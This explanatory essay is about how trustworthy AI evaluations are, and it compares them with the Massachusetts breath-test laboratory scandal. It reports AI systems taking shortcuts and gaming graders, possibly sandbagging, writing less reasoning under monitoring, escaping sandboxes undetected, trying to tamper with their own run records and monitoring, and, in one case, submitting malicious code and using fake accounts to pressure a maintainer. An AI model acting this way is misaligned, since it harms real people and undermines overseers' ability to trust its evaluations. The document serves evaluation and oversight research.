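The best way to find out whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test is to change its reason for suspicion and keep everything else the same. In a small experiment of this kind, peralice (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026) gave models tasks that offered a tempting shortcut, and began some prompts with an extra sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34 to 7 per cent, but for Fable 5.1 the share fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the result probably applies to Mythos 5.2 too.

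The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The extra sentence was the cue that had looked most telling in earlier work, so other cues may have smaller effects. A sentence about measuring behaviour may also work as a hint to behave well, whether or not the model believes it is being tested. In June, Anthropic had reported that evaluations and real use were largely distinguishable in Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour.

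A large effect would make a test misleading. If a model recognises a share q of test runs, the evaluator sees:

observed rate = q × rate when it recognises the test + (1 − q) × rate when it does not

With q at 96 per cent and peralice's two rates, the observed rate is 0.96 × 7 + 0.04 × 34, or about 8 per cent. If the model rarely suspected a test in ordinary use, it would take the shortcut about four times as often there. This example combines two unrelated studies and treats considering a test as recognising one, so it only illustrates how large the error could be. Running more tests would narrow the margin of error around the 8 per cent but would not move the estimate closer to 34.

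A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer.

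In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

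Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspected a simulation. This seems right, because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones can do harm outside a test. Evaluators sometimes cause this mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence, because it may not continue when the model no longer suspects one.

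Newer Claude models behaved better in the recreated exercise. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Adding and removing cues at random, as peralice did, could help settle the question.

### Deliberate underperformance

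A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a developer releases a model without extra safeguards only if it solves at most 31 of 200 dangerous tasks. A model that can solve 60 but deliberately fails half of them will score 30 and be released without those safeguards. The statistics behind the limit assume that the model tried its best.

A breath instrument can reject a weak blow because it measures airflow separately from alcohol, but an evaluation harness has no separate measure of effort. The nearest substitute is the model's written reasoning, which might reveal a plan to fail, but AISI's findings suggest that this reasoning is becoming less dependable as evidence. GPT-6 Astra needed no written working to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about six minutes.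 Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning on request, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew that a monitor was watching.

None of this shows a model deliberately failing a dangerous-capability test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the company's monitoring found no sandbagging. But it ranks Mythos 5.1 among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, which the company takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

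An evaluator could briefly train a copy of the model on similar tasks and then retest it. If the score rose by far more than such brief training could teach, the model had probably been holding back. A small change would be less informative, since the training might have failed to draw out the capability.

### Questions the model has already seen

A model needn't recognise a test to get a misleading score. It may simply have seen the answers in training, as OpenAI feared with Astra's ExploitBench result. Suppose a model gets every leaked question right, and the leaked and unleaked questions are equally hard. Then:

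real success rate = (score − leaked share) / (1 − leaked share)

If 40 per cent of the questions leaked and the model answers all of those correctly, a score of 70 per cent means it got only 50 per cent of the remaining questions right. Developers rarely know what share leaked. Some publish a contamination disclosure, which Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes as a statement that a model accidentally trained on its own test data. Simula found that, in the system cards it reviewed, Anthropic disclosed more about this than OpenAI or Google did.

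Keeping the questions secret is a stronger safeguard. On 27 July 2026 NIST announced its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme, which tests models on data that their developers cannot see. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, researchers can contribute datasets and learn how leading models perform on them, and developers can submit models for comparison on the same questions. The programme is voluntary, starts with models that handle both images and text in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, and will grow in four phases. NIST warns that results from the few early datasets should not be taken to predict performance across all real-world uses, and that publishing a result does not mean approving a product.

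AITE should reduce leaks of test questions, but it was not designed to detect whether a model recognises a test, and the first subjects it covers do not include deception or hacking. The questions may also be hard to keep secret. If a developer runs its model on its own servers, every question passes through them, so NIST would need an agreement barring the developer from keeping the questions, or would have to run the model itself.

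### Shortcuts through the test

Secret questions also don't help if a model can succeed without the ability that the test is meant to measure. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this a failure of protocol validity in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*.

Their audit tool, HackDetect, uses a language model to look for three things in the records of a run: a shortcut that the test left open, evidence that the tested model used it, and credit from the grader for the result. A run counts as misleading if an empty submission gets full marks, even though the model used no trick, but not if the model reads a hidden answer file and submits its own work. The table gives an example and a repair for each type of opening.

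| What the test exposes | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Published answers | Models found the source paper and copied its solution | Conceal where the task came from, and use solutions that nobody can look up |
| Hidden files | A model could read the tests and the corrected code | Store them physically apart from the model's workspace |
| How the test generates its data | A model tried about 200,000 random seeds, found the right one and made the best choice every round | Hide or vary the settings |
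| Feedback during the run | Models reconstructed a hidden target from repeated feedback | Limit feedback that reveals the score |
| The grader | An empty submission earned full marks | Check submissions, reset the environment and attack the grader before use |

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. The worst result was on Frontier Science, a set of research problems on which two models made 960 attempts in total. Of the 494 successful runs, 331 (67 per cent) relied on a shortcut, usually copying from the source paper. Counting those 331 as failures would cut the success rate from 51 to 17 per cent, although the models might have solved some of the problems without the shortcut.

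Frontier Science is not typical. Apart from one small benchmark with a similar rate, no other group of runs was above 22 per cent, and several of those groups contained only runs that already looked suspicious. Five groups had no misleading runs, but four of those were internal test suites, which outsiders will find hard to check. (Three of the five researchers work at Tencent.) On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled, HackDetect caught 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged two of 12 honest solutions.

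In five cases, the researchers could compare scores obtained with and without the shortcut. The shortcuts added between 0.447 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest increase was on Frontier Science, where runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the rest averaged 0.403. Those two groups may have differed in other ways, so the shortcut may not explain the whole gap. The five cases also don't show how much shortcuts raise scores on the average benchmark.

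HackDetect looks at what models did in actual runs, while BenchJack attacks a benchmark to show what is possible. Many of the models' actions in HackDetect were ordinary, such as searching the web or saving a result for reuse. In one speed test, a model stored its answers during the warm-up and looked them up during the timed run. A programmer might do the same at work, but here it meant that the test no longer measured the algorithm's speed.

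### Keeping the instrument out of reach

According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to alter the records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. In these cases the agents' written reasoning remained transparent, and METR, an independent evaluator, found no evidence of successful tampering with it. If a subject has altered its evaluation, the score is not evidence until somebody establishes which settings and grader produced it.

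A driver touches only the mouthpiece of a breath instrument. If drivers could change its settings, a calibration certificate from the previous month would not show that the instrument was still accurate. An AI evaluation needs the same separation. The grader, the answers and the log should be on a different machine from the model, with passwords that the model cannot obtain. The model's access should end before grading begins, and the grader should treat the submission as untrusted, because it can contain instructions aimed at a grading model.

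AISI researchers asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 per cent of episodes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all episodes. The researchers used a pre-release version without its safeguards and told it to escape, so the figure measures its ability and not its inclination. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

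After its own incident, AISI (2026) concluded that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. But strict isolation can make a test less realistic. For example, a programming assistant normally has internet access, and a model may notice when it is missing. Isolating the grader doesn't have this problem, because models don't have access to a grader in ordinary work. Evaluators should therefore always isolate the grader, and replace the internet with a closed copy when a task could be dangerous, even if the copy makes the test easier to recognise.

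### Which remedies help

The main remedies address different problems. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence so far.

| Remedy | Recognising the test | Failing on purpose | Leaked questions | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret questions | No | No | Yes, until they leak | Partly |
| Realistic tasks | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Comparison with records of real use | Yes, but late | Partly | Partly | Partly |
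| Evidence from model internals | Partly | Partly | Little | Little |
| Isolated grader | No | No | No | Partly |

Realistic tasks remove some of the cues that reveal a test. Anthropic bases some of its audit scenarios on real internal sessions, but does so sparingly because this can fit the audit too closely to one situation, and one model's transcripts can look unnatural to another. It also acknowledges that flaws in its simulated computers can show a model that it is being tested. More convincing tests might also teach models that realistic situations are often tests, and models may then treat more real situations as simulated, which is the mistake Mythos 5 made.

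Records of real use give the most direct evidence of how a model behaves outside a test, but they arrive after people have started using the model. A limited release to staff or a few customers would produce some of them earlier. Detecting rare behaviour takes many records. If a monitor that never misses a case finds none in 30,000 independent sessions, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 10,000. If the monitor catches only half the cases, the bound doubles to 1 in 5,000, and if the model can evade the monitor, there is no reliable bound.

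A model's internals could show that it recognises a test even when it does not say so. Researchers can also weaken the internal signal associated with tests while the model runs (a technique called steering) to see whether it behaves worse. For comparison, they would need to disturb an unrelated signal by the same amount, because any disturbance might change the model's behaviour. Readings of the internal signal also need calibration, but as with other model organisms, recognition planted for that purpose may not resemble the natural kind.

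A calibration certificate for the harness can show that the grader correctly scores what a model does during the test, but not that the model would do the same elsewhere. Breath-test laboratories have never had to certify the equivalent for their control tests, because the gas behaves the same whether or not anyone is measuring it.

A certificate that covered recognition would also go out of date quickly. Anyone who tried peralice's extra sentence on Fable 5.1 would have found almost no effect and might reasonably have stopped worrying. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 ten weeks after publishing the system card for 5.1, and the same sentence cut the new model's shortcut-taking by about four fifths. Developers should repeat this comparison for every new model and publish the difference next to the safety scores that depend on it.

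## When the testing body itself fails

A certificate for an instrument or a harness is worth little if the body that issues it hides its own mistakes. In Massachusetts, the laboratory that certified the state's breath instruments worked for more than three years without a written calibration procedure and withheld hundreds of records of failed calibrations. Courts excluded nearly eight years of results, and an estimated 27,000 people gained new grounds to challenge their cases.

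### Calibration by word of mouth

The laboratory was the Office of Alcohol Testing (OAT), a unit of the State Police crime laboratory. It had a supervising scientist, Melissa O'Meara, and three other scientists, who certified every instrument once a year. Prosecutors could usually introduce OAT's certificates without calling a scientist, because Massachusetts courts treated them as routine records.

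In 2011 the state began using a new instrument, Dräger's Alcotest 9510, and about 600 defendants later challenged its reliability. Judge Robert Brennan heard ten days of testimony in early 2017. In *Commonwealth v. Ananias* (2017), he accepted the instrument, its source code and the 2,100-to-1 ratio, but rejected the way OAT had calibrated the instruments before September 2014.

Until then, OAT's scientists had calibrated instruments using tick-box worksheets that left out important details, such as how closely the infrared and fuel-cell readings had to agree. O'Meara testified that staff passed on such details by "word of mouth around the lab". Brennan reasoned that nobody could assume a particular scientist had known the right standard or applied it. He presumptively excluded results from instruments last certified between June 2011 and 14 September 2014, but let prosecutors try to prove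 that OAT had calibrated a particular instrument properly.

The hearing also exposed a fault that years of annual certification had missed. The Alcotest 9510 should report an error if its two sensors' readings differ by more than 38 micrograms per litre of breath, or about 0.008 in the American unit. In a database of 93,000 tests, the defence found 15 where the gap was larger but the instrument had reported a result anyway. By the time a Dräger manager testified, technicians had inspected 90 of the state's approximately 350 instruments, and all 90 had the wrong limit, some too wide and others too narrow. Dräger blamed its own programmers, and OAT could not change the setting. Brennan called the situation "mystifying and disturbing" but found that it did not make the instrument unreliable.

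### The worksheets that OAT held back

After the ruling, prosecutors who wanted to use an older result had to call OAT's scientists as witnesses. At one of these hearings, in August 2017, a judge found that OAT had not disclosed worksheets showing that an instrument had failed calibration. Brennan had ordered OAT to produce all the worksheets, but defence lawyers had received far more through a freedom of information request than OAT had given him.

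Brennan's second decision (January 2019), attached to Hallinan's *Application for Direct Appellate Review* (2022), gives the agreed numbers. The last row of this table follows from the decision's figures.

| | Given to the court | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worksheets | 1,976 | 432 | 2,408 |
| Failed calibrations | 11 | 432 | 443 |
| Share that failed | 0.6% | 100% | 18% |

Brennan had therefore judged OAT's methods on records that showed a failure rate of about one in 180, when the true rate was nearly one in five. OAT retested or repaired instruments that failed, so the true rate does not mean that a fifth of the instruments in police stations were faulty.

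O'Meara told investigators that the failed worksheets were irrelevant because no driver had taken a test on an instrument that had not eventually passed. This argument has some force where the manufacturer had repaired the instrument in between. But before September 2014, OAT's practice after a first failure was to set the instrument aside for a while and try again. An unstable instrument that passes half the time would have a 75 per cent chance (1 − 0.5²) of passing at least one of two attempts, and a certificate that mentions only the pass would hide the problem. An AI developer who reruns a failed harness check until it passes, and keeps only the last log, would create the same false impression.

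State investigators spent six weeks examining how OAT handled requests for evidence. They found that it had withheld evidence favourable to defendants for years and disregarded court orders, as Justice Gaziano recounts in *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023). Prosecutors requested records on an OAT form with four checkboxes, and OAT demanded a court order for anything else. O'Meara told colleagues to remove failed worksheets from the packages they sent out. Prosecutors did not know this and had been assuring judges that the disclosure was complete. The state dismissed O'Meara in October 2017.

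The case shows the risk of trusting routine records, as courts do. OAT's worksheets were genuine, and its scientists had filled them in before anyone knew which drivers they would affect. But OAT was deceptive in choosing which worksheets to hand over, and this came to light only after a second set arrived by another route and the scientists had to answer questions.

### When to trust the laboratory again

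In 2018 the two sides agreed to extend the exclusion. Prosecutors would stop trying to prove the reliability of individual instruments, except in the most serious cases, such as those involving a death, a serious injury or a driver's fifth offence. The state would also pay to notify everyone affected. The two sides could not agree on when the exclusion should end. Prosecutors proposed 31 August 2017, when the defence received the missing worksheets, but the defence wanted it to last until an outside body had accredited OAT.

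Brennan chose a middle course. In 2017 he had called accreditation "a laudable goal" and doubted that its absence made OAT's work unreliable. Now he required OAT to apply to the ANSI-ASQ National Accreditation Board (ANAB) and show the application was substantially likely to succeed. His six other conditions concerned openness. OAT had to adopt rules for disclosing evidence or hand that task to another unit. It also had to train its staff in their legal duties and publish the rules, the training materials, its application and ANAB's requirements online.

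OAT met the last condition on 18 April 2019, according to the Boston Municipal and District Court Departments' *Memorandum of Decision on Commonwealth's Motion to Admit Breath Tests Results*. Brennan admitted results from instruments certified on or after that date. He was still uneasy that neither side's lawyers had received ANAB's assessment, written on 12 June, until 8 July. He considered extending the exclusion as a further penalty, but decided that OAT's other improvements outweighed the delay.

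The cut-off depends on the date OAT certified the instrument, not the date of the test. Because OAT certified instruments annually, some tests from early 2020 could still be excluded.

### Suspended again

OAT earned its accreditation, as the Associated Press reported in *judge clears way for use of breath test evidence*, but more problems followed. *MA Breath Test Litigation, OAT, and Steps Forward* (Bernard, O'Sullivan and Rall, 2023) lists "blank fields" in test data, a dispute over cleaning guidelines introduced during the pandemic, and lapses in recertifying operators. According to *Mass. Judge Orders State Exclusion of Breathalyzer Tests in OUI Cases* (2021), Joseph Bernard, the lead defence lawyer, alleged that OAT had not told defendants about software malfunctions and that its cleaning method might have damaged the instruments.

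Most of the state's district attorneys had already stopped using breath results when Brennan suspended their use statewide in November 2021. He lifted the suspension in January 2022. In the ruling, quoted in *Judge Clears Way for Mass. Police to Resume Using Breathalyzers* (2022), he wrote that "there is no perfect source code; there is no flawless machine". He remained satisfied with the instrument but said it was an open question whether OAT could earn the legal community's trust.

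A second settlement, in April 2022, created an ombudsman for disputes over evidence and a working group of prosecutors and defence lawyers. It also provided for a video recording of a calibration with both sides present. That August, ANAB renewed the accreditation for four years. The settlement seems to suit OAT's history better than accreditation alone, because it gave the people most likely to object a regular view of the laboratory's work.

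### What defendants still had to show

Most of the people affected had not gone to trial. Police stopped Lindsay Hallinan at a checkpoint in 2013, and her breath test showed 0.23. Her lawyer thought the case was unwinnable, and she admitted to sufficient facts for a guilty finding, which Massachusetts courts treat much like a guilty plea. She later asked to withdraw the admission.

Under Massachusetts law, she had to prove that egregious government misconduct had occurred in her case before her plea and had influenced her decision to plead. The first requirement was nearly impossible to meet because OAT had hidden the evidence. In April 2023 the state's highest court therefore adopted a conclusive presumption of misconduct, which prosecutors cannot rebut. Anyone whose case included a result from an affected instrument no longer has to prove the misconduct, and prosecutors cannot use the result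 at a new trial.

Defendants must still show a reasonable probability that they would not have pleaded guilty if they had known of the misconduct. Judges look at how much the breath result added to the other evidence, whether the misconduct would have discredited an important witness or changed the lawyer's advice, and how good the plea deal was. Hallinan succeeded because the police had dealt with her only briefly and her lawyer swore that he would have advised her to go to trial.

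The court had dismissed many drug convictions after scandals in the state's drug laboratories, but it refused to dismiss all the drunk-driving cases. A drug prosecution usually fails without proof that the substance was illegal, but a prosecutor can prove drunk driving from an officer's observations, sobriety tests or the driver's own words.

The court also capped any new sentence at the original one, so that fear of a harsher penalty would not deter people from coming forward. The cap did not protect Hallinan, because her original sentence had been unlawfully lenient for a second offence. She faced at least 30 days' confinement if convicted again, and the court gave her the option of dropping her challenge.

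Silvia (2023), in *Breath Test Litigation Update*, notes that the court left open whether the presumption covers the most serious offences or results from the older Alcotest 7110. Silvia, a former lead prosecutor in the litigation, doubts that OAT's dysfunction began only in 2011.

### Pleas that stood

Later appeals show how much the remaining requirement matters. In *Commonwealth vs. Amber Ivy* (September 2024), the Massachusetts Appeals Court let Ivy's plea stand. A trooper had followed a car that was throwing sparks at 80 miles an hour and that nearly hit the median barrier. Ivy failed several sobriety tests, and prosecutors dropped other charges in return for her plea.

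Charles Crump persuaded a trial judge to set aside his plea, but prosecutors appealed. In *Commonwealth v. Charles Crump, Jr*, Henry (2025) sent the case back because the trial judge had not held an evidentiary hearing or made findings.

| Defendant | Reading | Other evidence | Lawyer's statement about advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallinan | 0.23 | Brief encounter, failed sobriety tests, admitted three drinks | Would have advised a trial | She may withdraw the plea |
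| Ivy | 0.14 | Dangerous driving, failed sobriety tests, admitted one drink | Would have considered a trial | The plea stands |
| Crump | 0.14 | One-car crash, slurred speech, admitted drinking | The misconduct "may have affected" it | The trial judge must hold a hearing |

The defendant with the highest reading had the strongest claim, because a high number from a discredited laboratory may have persuaded someone with a good defence to plead guilty. Henry explains that courts consider the size of a reading because it may have influenced the decision to plead, not because they treat it as accurate.

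In *Commonwealth vs. Jeanine M. Cappello* (2024), the Massachusetts Appeals Court again refused to undo an admission. In June 2025 the court upheld another refusal and called the case an "excellent example" of why defendants must show an effect on their plea (Massachusetts Appeals Court, 2025).

Appeals cannot show what share of the 27,000 cases survived, because prosecutors do not contest every request. A judge vacated Ryan Vibber's plea in 2023 without objection, and the court dismissed the charge that December when prosecutors were not ready to proceed. Vibber then asked the state to refund $993 for a compulsory alcohol course and $500 for restoring his licence, but a judge refused. In *Application for Direct Appellate Review*, his lawyer, Corridan (2026), asks the state's highest court to decide whether Massachusetts must repay such fees, and argues that some defendants will not bother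 to clear their names without a refund.

### Finding the people affected

Massachusetts could identify affected drivers by instrument and certification date. New Jersey had more trouble doing this after *Cassidy*, the case about the missing thermometer check, because its list of affected drivers was incomplete.

Thomas Zingis was convicted of drink-driving in 2018, and prosecutors wanted a heavier sentence because of a 2012 conviction. He argued that they had to prove the earlier case did not involve an instrument calibrated by the coordinator accused in *Cassidy*. They replied that his county was unaffected and that he had never received a notification letter. Two courts accepted this, but an appeals court did not, because nobody had shown how the state compiled its notification list.

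The state's highest court asked a retired judge to investigate, and his 370-page report confirmed that the state had failed to identify or notify everyone. Noriega (2024), in *State v. Thomas Zingis*, then set out a way to check each case using two sets of records. One is a spreadsheet of 236,664 breath tests that lists the instrument and the preceding calibration date for each. The other is 1,046 files on instruments the coordinator calibrated. A prosecutor uses the old court summons number to find the test, then compares the instrument's serial number with the files.

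Prosecutors must make this check and give the defence the result before they seek a heavier sentence based on an arrest between November 2008 and April 2016. The court ordered the state to publish both sets of records, after removing names, birth dates and licence details from the spreadsheet, so anyone with the summons number can repeat the check.

The retired judge used Zingis's own case as an example. The records showed a reading of 0.178 from an instrument that the coordinator had not calibrated, so Zingis's earlier conviction was probably sound. The prosecutors had reached the right answer, but they had relied on the absence of a letter, which proved nothing while the mailing list had gaps.

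### What accreditation checks

Accreditation is an outside body's finding that a laboratory is competent to do particular tests. The usual standard for testing and calibration laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, covers staff training, method validation, traceability, measurement uncertainty, records and impartiality. It also requires a laboratory that discovers faulty work to assess the effect on earlier results and, where necessary, tell its customers and recall the work.

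The ten steps in ANAB's process include a review of the laboratory's documents, a visit from an assessor who lists any faults, and proof from the laboratory that it has corrected them. Annual visits follow. An assessor would almost certainly have noticed that OAT had no written calibration procedure, and might also have questioned its arithmetic. O'Meara added a 5 per cent system error to a 2 per cent error in the gas to get an uncertainty of 7 per cent. If the two errors are independent and expressed on the same basis, the combined figure is √(5² + 2²), or about 5.4 per cent.

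Accreditation is much weaker against concealment. Assessors look at a sample of the files, usually on a visit the laboratory knows about, and a missing worksheet is hard to notice unless somebody has numbered the attempts. Accreditation also did not prevent the problems that led to the 2021 suspension. It applies only to a stated list of tests, so it does not show that a test is a good guide to the danger people care about.

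Proficiency testing checks the answers instead of the paperwork, by comparing each laboratory's result on a shared sample with an assigned value:

z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / permitted standard deviation

A z-score between −2 and 2 is normally satisfactory, and one below −3 or above 3 requires action. Suppose an organiser sends AI evaluators a model with a planted fault that appears in 40 per cent of conversations, and sets the permitted standard deviation at 4 percentage points. An evaluator that reports 27 per cent has a z-score of −3.25 and probably has a faulty test.

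Such a comparison can miss errors that the participants share. If the organiser takes the assigned value from the participants' average and they all use the same flawed grader, they will all pass. Laboratories may also take special care with a sample they recognise, much as a model may behave better when it detects a test. Blind samples, disguised as ordinary work, avoid this but are harder to arrange. Neither kind of sample would have revealed OAT's hidden worksheets.

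### Who checks the AI evaluators

No accreditation body appears to run a programme for testing advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. Accredited firms certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, but that standard covers how a company organises its work, not whether a particular score is correct. ISO/IEC 17025 could in principle apply, because it is open to any testing laboratory, but an evaluator would need a validated method with a stated uncertainty, which few dangerous-capability tests have.

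Proficiency testing is also undeveloped. NIST's AITE programme compares models, not the organisations that test them. Government institutes in the International Network have tested the same models in joint exercises. These exercises could become a proficiency scheme if somebody supplied models with known faults and published each participant's result.

For now, outside scrutiny depends mainly on agreements between developers and evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members at METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

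OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

OpenAI's arrangement involves more organisations, so if one makes a mistake, another is more likely to check it. Anthropic's gives METR broader access, and the Massachusetts case suggests that broad access matters more than the number of assessors for finding concealment. OAT's four-box form was also, in a sense, an agreed scope, and it left out the failed worksheets. An assessor limited to a named topic may never see an abandoned run that would change the conclusion.

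Redaction and delay are reasonable when a report contains security details or dangerous methods, but they can also hide embarrassing findings. Each report could state how many passages the developer removed and why, and a second outside body could read the originals. Any delay should have a fixed limit and end no later than the release the report concerns, unless the release committee has already read the full findings.

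Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison is fair for access but not for power, because bank examiners work for a public authority and a bank cannot end the examination by cancelling a contract. METR also assesses both companies, so a blind spot in its methods could affect both. None of the agreements amounts to accreditation, since the developer chooses its assessor and nobody certifies that the assessor is competent.

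### How to correct a score after release

An evaluator who finds a fault after release has to work out which decisions it affected. The procedure proposed here is based on the breath-test cases.

If a testing body failed, the developer would first need a list of the affected release decisions. *Zingis* shows the value of two records that share a key, in that case an instrument's serial number. The record of each release decision could likewise list the run numbers and harness versions behind the scores used. A search would then find the affected decisions in minutes, and an outside reviewer could repeat it. Without these links, the developer would have to rely on staff members' memories.

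Notice should go to everyone who used the score, including the release committee, outside assessors, regulators and customers who chose safeguards based on it. A warning on a website, like the one that followed Liu's audit, is not enough on its own. A register of recipients would help, and a public notice would cover anyone missing from it. Nobody should treat the lack of a notice as proof that a score is sound.

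The next step is to correct the result, either by regrading the stored attempts, much as Minnesota recalculated its control tests, or by rerunning the test. Someone outside the team that made the mistake should check the correction.

Models already released need a further rule, which could follow the two steps in *Hallinan*. Once reviewers establish that a fault affected a group of scores, the developer would set aside the whole group without requiring proof that each score was wrong. The release committee would then ask whether it would have made the same decision without that model's score.

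The developer, though, should have to prove that the release is still justified, as it should at the original release. Hallinan had to show that the misconduct mattered to her plea, a requirement that respects the finality of convictions. Suppose a grader rejected correct attacks, and a model was released with light safeguards after scoring 12 per cent against a limit of 20. If expert tests and records of real use independently support the decision, the model could stay available during a retest. If the score was the main evidence, the developer should apply the safeguards required above the limit until the new result arrives.

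This works for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can publish a warning and stop distributing the weights but cannot recall the copies, so the case for an outside check before release is much stronger for downloadable models.

### Whether accreditation is worth the cost

Both outside checks and failures cost money. By February 2017, before anyone uncovered the missing worksheets, Brennan had approved $351,597 in public funds for the defence, and one of the state's experts had received $125,000. Notices, new hearings and a second round of litigation came later. Written procedures and numbered worksheets would have cost OAT very little.

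The slow pace of accreditation is a more serious difficulty. The state ordered OAT to obtain accreditation within a year, but OAT applied after 16 months, and ANAB assessed it about four months later. Anthropic released a new version of Fable within about ten weeks of the previous one, so accreditors could not approve each model if the process took 20 months. They could still assess the evaluator's general competence, including how it validates a changed grader and handles a failed check. They would then sample recent evaluations at annual visits and make extra checks after a major change to the methods.

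Accreditation could also entrench the industry it is meant to check. Developers employ many of the people who understand these tests, and those people could write a standard that matches what developers already do. A costly process would favour large evaluators over small ones that might be more critical. Laboratories generally pay for their own accreditation, which gives an accreditor some reason to keep them as customers. Funding accreditation through a levy on all large developers would weaken that incentive, particularly if a public body assigned an accreditor to each evaluator.

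Compulsory accreditation would be premature while so few dangerous-capability tests have a known error rate. Assessors would mostly be checking whether evaluators had followed their own untested methods. Blind proficiency tests and a public log of failed harness checks could start sooner. The log would need numbered entries, and outside assessors would need direct access to the system that assigns the numbers.
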